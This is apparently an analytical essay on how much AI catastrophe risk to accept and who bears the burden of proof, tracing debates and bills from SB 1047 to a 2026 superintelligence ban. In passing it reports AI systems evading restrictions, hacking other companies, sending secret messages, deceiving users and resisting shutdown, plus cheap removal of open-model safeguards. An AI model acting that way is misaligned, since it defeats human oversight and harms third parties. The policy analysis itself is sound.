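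In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that Bostrom's reasoning would have led every earlier generation to stake humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that he does not hold this view all things considered, but that governments come closer to it than to treating all possible future people equally. They spend far more on their current citizens than on storing nuclear waste or preventing climate change. The reader fairly replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether they exist. Even slight concern for whether they exist would keep the acceptable risk in the table low. If each future life counted for a thousandth of a present one, the third row would still be about one in 160,000.

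Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, shares Bostrom's old concern for future generations but now considers it unnecessary to bring them into arguments about AI. He is wary of any calculation that multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous number of people. He thinks the danger to people already alive is reason enough to act, since he puts the current risk well above 10%.

### Consent

*Full speed ahead!*, Häggström's reply to Bostrom, objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who at least asks his passengers whether to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. If people were offered a thousand years of life in exchange for accepting even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, he suspects most would think the offer absurd.

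Bostrom replied in the same online discussion that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but still benefits from an analysis of the risks. An AI launch, however, affects many people, and their interests conflict. Bostrom himself says that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch, while the young and comfortable lose less by waiting. An average hides this conflict, since a launch that raised average life expectancy could still be a very bad risk for a healthy child.

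Häggström accepts that requiring each person's consent would prohibit any project that affects the whole world, so he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. HSE makes a more modest allowance for people who have a risk imposed on them. It tolerates a risk of death of up to one in 1,000 a year for workers but only one in 10,000 for members of the public. The same tenfold reduction would lower Jones's 26.5% to less than 3%, still far above Russell's target.

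### Whether a looser limit would still stop AI

A government could adopt one of Jones's limits instead of Russell's, such as 1.9% or 4.9% for the whole technology. Expert opinion is more useful for judging limits of this size. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median forecaster put the risk at 0.38%, below both limits, and the median AI expert put it at 3%, between the two. A regulator could at least hold a meaningful hearing about such numbers. A developer whose chief executive had put the risk at 10% would have trouble meeting either limit.

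The limit would also have to apply to all releases combined. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from AI development as a whole. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model, because the risks add up. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

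## AI bills that require proof of safety or prohibit development

Legislators who want to prevent an AI catastrophe have left probabilities out of their bills, so they have not had to choose between Jones's limits and Russell's. The numbers in the best-known American bills describe the size of a model, the damage it might do or the length of a prison sentence. Instead of setting a maximum probability, each bill specifies what must be shown and who must show it.

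### The duty to exclude a hazardous capability

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047. It applied to any AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and to any model likely to perform as well. Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, noted that nobody had yet trained a model with that many calculations, but expected the next generation to pass the threshold.

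The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the March version. Before training such a model, a developer had to consider whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. The developer had to allow for a safety margin and for changes that others might later make to the model. If it concluded that the model met this standard, it had to certify this under penalty of perjury.

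The bill defined a capability as hazardous if it could help somebody cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or do at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered a model that did $500 million of damage on its own, through acts that would be crimes if a person committed them, and other threats of similar severity. The harm had to be significantly harder to cause without a model covered by the bill, so a developer could disregard help that anyone can get from a textbook. Some companies' own safety policies let them excuse a model because a competitor's is equally dangerous, but the bill did not.

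Tests alone could hardly have ruled out the possibility that a capable model would give useful help with a weapon. Suppose testers try to get such help 1,000 times and fail every time. By the rule of three, the model might still help in 0.3% of attempts. At that rate, someone who tried another 1,000 times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

A developer that could not exclude the danger could still train the model if it protected the model from theft, built in a way to shut it down, followed official guidance and industry best practice, and wrote a safety protocol that included tests. It could not start training, however, if an unreasonable risk remained that someone would use the model to cause one of these harms. A similar rule applied to release. After training, the developer had to test the model and could then certify it as safe.

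So the duty that sounded most like Russell's was never a condition for building a model. A developer that failed it had to do more work, much as an aircraft manufacturer that cannot calculate how reliable its software is has to follow a demanding process for writing it. In April the California Legislature made this clearer in *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a marked-up copy of the bill that replaces "require" with "authorize" and renames the safety determination a "limited duty exemption."

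### Whether anyone could have complied

In June 2024 the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng objected that developers might be liable if other people used their models to cause damage on this scale. Ng wrote that it was "practically impossible for any AI builder to ensure" that nobody would do so (quoted in Marcus, *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047*). Fortune (2024) reported that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that the bill would harm smaller developers, and that Nancy Pelosi called it "well-intentioned but ill informed." Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in the field, supported the bill.

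Some opponents of California's AI safety bill said it would require developers to prove that no use of a model could lead to catastrophe. In a letter, researchers at Caltech called this "virtually impossible." Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary sympathetic to the bill, agrees that nobody could prove this but points out that the bill did not require it. When the Caltech letter was published, the bill required "reasonable assurance," which its text said "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty."

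Rejecting a safety law because the people it covers cannot guarantee safety would mean rejecting nearly all safety laws. A hospital cannot guarantee that its surgeons will never harm a patient, and a chemical company cannot foresee everything its customers will do. Both still have to take care, and after an accident a court decides whether they did. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes AI companies, compared AI with explosives. Governments regulate how manufacturers make explosives, who may buy them and what sellers have to report, even though no manufacturer can prevent all misuse.

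This reply works for SB 1047 because the bill required little certainty. It would not work for a target of one in 100 million a year, because a developer that took every precaution known in 2024 still could not have shown that it met the target. The opponents described Wiener's bill as if it were much like Russell's proposal.

Weil, who teaches law, worried instead that developers would be too hard to punish. California's attorney general would have had to prove that a developer's safety plan did not provide reasonable assurance, which would be extraordinarily difficult if nobody had thought of a better plan at the time. Ignorance about AI safety therefore protects a developer when the government has the burden of proof, though it would stop a developer that had to prove its model safe.

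Weil therefore wanted developers to pay for any harm that arose from the inherent dangers of these models, however careful they had been. Developers would also have to carry insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models. Under this approach, courts would not have to decide whether a safety plan was good enough, but it would do little about harms too large for any insurance policy to cover. To make companies take such harms seriously in advance, Weil proposed that courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse.

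### Open models

The charge that the bill amounted to a ban was stronger for open models, which anyone can download, because their developers cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. Li argued that the bill's "kill switch" requirement would therefore end open AI development. The legislature had already amended the bill in June to limit the requirement to copies under the developer's control, but one clause still seemed to cover every model. According to Brookings, the final version corrected that clause.

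Even without the kill switch, developers of open models were at a disadvantage. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can block dangerous requests, but users of an open model can remove the safeguards. Brookings cites a case in which this took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50. The developer of an open model would therefore have had to rely on the model lacking the dangerous ability. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page by the bill's supporters, makes much the same point in the bill's defense, saying that developers could publish any model they had tested and reasonably found to have no highly hazardous capabilities.

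SB 1047 could have become a de facto ban on the most capable open models. A participant in the online discussion of *Guide to SB 1047* pointed out that much software is insecure, so any reasonably competent coding model might help somebody do $500 million of damage. A law that held developers responsible could rule out useful models that posed no threat to humanity's survival. The participant thought companies should perhaps secure their own software instead and accept that AI would try to break it.

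Weil accepted that the bill might substantially inhibit open development, but thought the danger justified that restriction. This position is reasonable if the harm is a biological weapon, because nobody can recall a model after publishing it. It is less convincing for cyberattacks, where defenders can use the same open model to find the flaws first.

### From assurance to care

Wiener made many concessions before the legislature passed the bill in August. *SB 1047*, a California State Assembly committee analysis, describes the removal of the limited duty exemption, so developers would no longer have to rule out hazardous capabilities. The table shows the main changes, most of them reported by Brookings.

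| Provision | Earlier versions | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care" to prevent unreasonable risk |
| Exemption for models without hazardous capabilities | Yes | No |
| Lying about safety in official documents | Perjury | Civil penalties |
| When the attorney general could sue | After unsafe practices, even without harm | Once critical harm had occurred or was imminent |
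| Models covered | Set by computing power | Set by computing power and a training cost above $100 million |

Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in American negligence law, and courts have been applying it for centuries. California already required it of everyone, including AI developers. The new wording gave companies more legal certainty, though Brookings thought it probably also made the duty less rigorous. The bill would still have required companies to publish a safety protocol and hire outside auditors every year.

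Anthropic had asked for the amendment that barred the attorney general from suing before harm was imminent. Brookings considers it the most significant amendment because it took away the state's power to punish a company whose carelessness had not yet hurt anyone. With most products, a lawsuit after an accident still gives other manufacturers a reason to be careful. But if the catastrophe were extinction, the state could have used the law only between the danger becoming imminent and the harm occurring.

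Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a company was using its model for anything risky. He also feared the law would give the public a false sense of security. He did not object that compliance would be impossible, and he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

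A year later Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, to follow what they have published, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who warn about dangers. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. It sets no limit on how likely a catastrophe may be, so a company can comply by publishing a weak policy and following it.

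New York's RAISE Act ended up much like California's SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this prohibition but kept the duties to publish a safety plan and report incidents. Neither state therefore requires developers to show that a model is safe. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) called recent reports of AI agents hacking companies "a warning shot to us all." SB 53 and RAISE require companies to report such incidents but would not by themselves stop a company from releasing its next model.

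### A prohibition that scientists and the public could lift

The October 2025 statement on superintelligence calls for prohibiting its development until there is both scientific consensus and public support, which puts the burden on the people who want to build it. The statement does not specify how many scientists would have to agree or who would decide whether they did.

A scientific consensus that AI is safe is different from a low probability of harm. Scientists might agree that a 1% risk was safe enough, or they might go on disagreeing about a model whose true risk was one in a billion. In the second case, their disagreement would keep the prohibition in place. The AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament were still far from a consensus after months of discussion.

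Public support is easier to measure, by a poll or a vote, but it may have little to do with the evidence on safety. People might reject a safe system because they feared losing their jobs, or accept a dangerous one because they hoped it would cure cancer. Requiring public support makes more sense as an answer to the problem of consent that Häggström raised, since everyone would bear the risk.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) turns a similar idea into a draft treaty. The treaty would postpone superintelligence until researchers had developed adequate ways to reduce the danger and governments had put them in place, which could take decades. The paper draws on the warning in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superintelligence with current methods would lead to extinction, but also discusses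 what governments should do if the chance of extinction were "only" 10%.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced a bill that combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. Sanders had proposed a different kind of halt that March in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

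According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the September bill permanently bans AI systems that outperform people in most domains or tasks, and those that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. No scientific finding would end this ban, so Congress would have to repeal or amend the law. The ban is therefore stricter than the October 2025 statement, under which even superintelligence could become legal.

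The first part of the definition changed before the sponsors introduced the bill. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed to ban systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. A ban on systems that match people would begin at a lower level of ability, which companies might already be near, depending on which tasks the government counted.

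The pause would cover "advanced" AI, which the sponsors define as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. That threshold is a tenth of the one in SB 1047. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. The pause would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

A developer would have no way to end the pause, whereas under Russell's rule it could at least try to produce the evidence. How long the pause lasted would depend on officials. The Department of Energy opened within two months of the 1977 law that created it, but it took over the staff of existing agencies. An AI department would have to recruit scarce specialists and write rules on a subject where experts disagree about basic methods. A president who opposed the law could prolong the pause by leaving posts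 empty, and one who wanted to end it could rush through weak rules.

After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the company would have to submit a plan before starting development and get final approval before releasing the system to the public. The department's officials, who have not yet been appointed, would decide what evidence to require. They could adopt Russell's number or accept extensive test results instead.

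### Traits that today's models have

The bill also prohibits anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic," which means any trait that could lead to superintelligence. In Reason, Del Schlangen counts six of these traits. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include deceiving people, changing one's own functions, getting around restrictions to hack into computers, and helping to design weapons of mass destruction.

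Schlangen's main objection is that companies already sell such systems. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that current models can hack into computers by circumventing restrictions and can "automate research to build smarter AI." If so, the permanent part of the bill would outlaw those models, and the pause would make little difference. The permanent part would apply even inside a company that had released nothing, and someone who had downloaded an open model could break the law by possessing it.

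Roll Call reported that Casar spoke hopefully about medical breakthroughs and told reporters the bill would not pause all AI. The sponsors also want the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests they expect companies to keep some models after altering them. For instance, a developer might train a model to stop resisting shutdown. But the ability to speed up AI research is largely the ability to write good software and plan experiments, and a model without those skills would be much less useful.

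Without a minimum frequency, the list could also become stricter as testing improved, as the Delaney Clause did when chemists learned to detect smaller residues. Suppose a single deception counts as displaying the trait, and a model deceives its user once in 10,000 conversations. The model would have a 99% chance of passing a test of 100 conversations and almost no chance of passing one of 100,000, so a company that tested more thoroughly would be more likely to find that it had broken the law.

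A person who violated the act could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty." Reason points out that the act covers reckless as well as intentional violations. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means knowingly taking a substantial and unjustified risk, so an engineer who suspected that a model had one of the traits might have to stop work even without proof.

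Casar has since suggested a narrower law against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. In November 2026 he said the restriction would last "until we have better control on the situation," which would make it a conditional halt. He hoped that some Republicans would support it. When asked how such a ban would work, he referred to the September bill, which Reason says uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

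### The case for and against stopping

The sponsors rely mainly on what AI companies have already said and done. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Sanders's office, cites promises by Meta to "stop development" and by OpenAI to "halt further development" if they could not make a system safe, and a similar commitment Anthropic made in 2023. Sanders and Casar present their bill as a way to hold the companies to these promises.

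They also cite recent failures of control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all acknowledged that their AI broke into other companies' systems. At OpenAI, more than 1,000 AI agents got onto the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages while evading the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Casar said the most advanced AI was "less regulated than the average food truck."

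These incidents are good evidence that companies do not reliably control their current systems, but nobody can use them to calculate a yearly chance of extinction. They matter most for deciding who should bear the burden of proof. A regulator would be unlikely to license a second reactor for an operator that took two weeks to notice a leak in the first, even if the leak hurt nobody. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) similarly urges governments to ban superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning.

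The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, called the proposed ban "a profound mistake" (ITIF, 2026). Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that AI's benefits are already tangible while many of its worst risks remain speculative, so safety research should continue alongside the development of more capable models. He also expected China to continue developing AI, so the United States would lose its lead without removing the danger.

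Castro's first argument compares the benefits of existing models with the risks of future ones. But the bill's pause would mostly deprive people of the benefits of future models, which are also uncertain. His argument about China is stronger. The bill would direct the government to seek an international ban and to use export controls, but the American pause would begin at once, whether or not China agreed to a ban. According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry objected to a mandatory domestic pause for this reason. If a Chinese company built superintelligence during the pause, Americans would face the same risk of extinction and have less influence over how the company handled it.

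Some groups that worry about superintelligence did not endorse the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" was necessary. Earlier that month he had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi Jinping.

### A halt without a demand for proof

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, but they reject the idea that developers should have to prove it safe. In *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that such a proof is probably impossible even in principle, and that it would probably not be worth it if it were possible.

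Like Dickson, they point out that a proof about the world can fail if its assumptions are wrong. Suppose somebody proves from a circuit diagram that a program can never change a particular memory cell. In a rowhammer attack, an attacker's program can still change that cell without writing to it, by rapidly rewriting the cells on either side so that the electrical disturbance spreads to it. The proof is valid for the circuit as drawn, but not for the physical chip.

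Yudkowsky and Soares say they approve of justified risks. They want AI development to stop because they believe superintelligence built with today's methods would almost certainly kill everyone. They compare AI to a car heading for a cliff, whose driver has to stop, rather than a car with faulty seat belts, whose driver might pull over to be careful.

Yudkowsky and Soares's position avoids the charge of an isolated demand for rigor. Someone who puts the chance of extinction above 90% can apply the most generous risk limits in Jones's model, apart from the few that assume infinite wealth, and still conclude that people should stop. But this position requires a stronger claim about AI than Russell's does. Russell can argue for a halt while admitting that he doesn't know the risk, because he expects the developer to supply the number. Yudkowsky and Soares have to convince people that the danger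 is extreme, and someone who accepts the median forecaster's estimate of 0.38% has little reason to agree.

They also need some way to decide when a halt should end, and a government that waited for scientists to feel ready would again depend on expert judgment. Representative Brad Sherman developed a more modest bill, the *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, in consultation with Soares, according to Sherman's office. Sherman considers a pause unlikely and complains that companies do virtually no research on truly catastrophic risks.

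### Proving the danger in court

Anthropic has proposed putting the burden of proof on the government. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that the company was circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that month that the draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

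Imminence is a poor test for a risk that accumulates over years. If AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance that it will do so tomorrow is about one in 36,500. The government might never be able to show that a catastrophe was imminent, even though the risk over a century would be about 63%. The test works better for a specific danger, such as a model that has started copying itself to other computers, but by then it may be too late for a court order.

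In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a stricter plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators into their labs. The government could block risky training as well as release. A company that had built a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," meaning that it would let the leading companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

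Amodei opposes a general pause, and his waiting period would end after a fixed time, whatever researchers had learned. Developers could therefore always comply with it, whereas they might never be able to meet Russell's target. Two or three months would give evaluators time to find some problems, but if they found none, they would still not know whether the yearly risk was one in a thousand or one in a billion.

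### Who loses when nobody knows

Suppose a company has built a powerful new model, and experts' estimates of the chance that it will cause a catastrophe run from one in a million to 10%. No available test can narrow the range. The table shows what would happen under several of the rules if it were impossible to prove what they require.

| Rule | What somebody has to show | Who has to show it | Result if nobody can |
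|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 | No hazardous capability | Developer | More safeguards; no release if the risk is unreasonable |
| SB 1047, final version | Lack of reasonable care, with harm done or imminent | Attorney general | Model stays in use |
| Superintelligence statement | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support | Those who want to build it | Prohibition continues |
| Ban Act, after the pause | Compliance with the new department's rules | Developer | No approval |
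| Anthropic's leaked bill | Imminent catastrophic risk | Government | Model stays in use |

The experts' estimates are the same in every row, so the outcome depends on who has to prove what. A legislature that assigns the burden of proof is therefore deciding how much risk to accept, even if nobody mentions a probability in the debate.

A short calculation shows what probability such a choice implies. Let p be the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe, H the harm if it does, and B the benefit that people lose if the government stops a harmless model. Stopping is better on average when

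p × H > (1 − p) × B

which is true when p is above B / (B + H). If the government may act only when a catastrophe is more likely than not, it is treating a needless halt as just as bad as the catastrophe. If it acts at 1%, it is treating the catastrophe as 99 times worse. Russell's limit of one in 100 million makes sense on this calculation if the catastrophe is about 100 million times worse than a year's needless halt.

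No court would reason in exact percentages, but a judge might treat a 10% chance of disaster next month as an "imminent risk," and a jory might find it unreasonable to accept even a 1% chance of killing thousands of people. Vague words let judges adapt the standard as they learn more, and companies have long worked under them. But a developer cannot know in advance what level of risk a jury will consider unreasonable, and two juries may disagree.

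The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office lists "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the terms that the federal draft would define, but the list gives no figure. The definition could require particular safeguards, which developers can show they have installed, or set a maximum probability of catastrophe, which they cannot yet show they have met.
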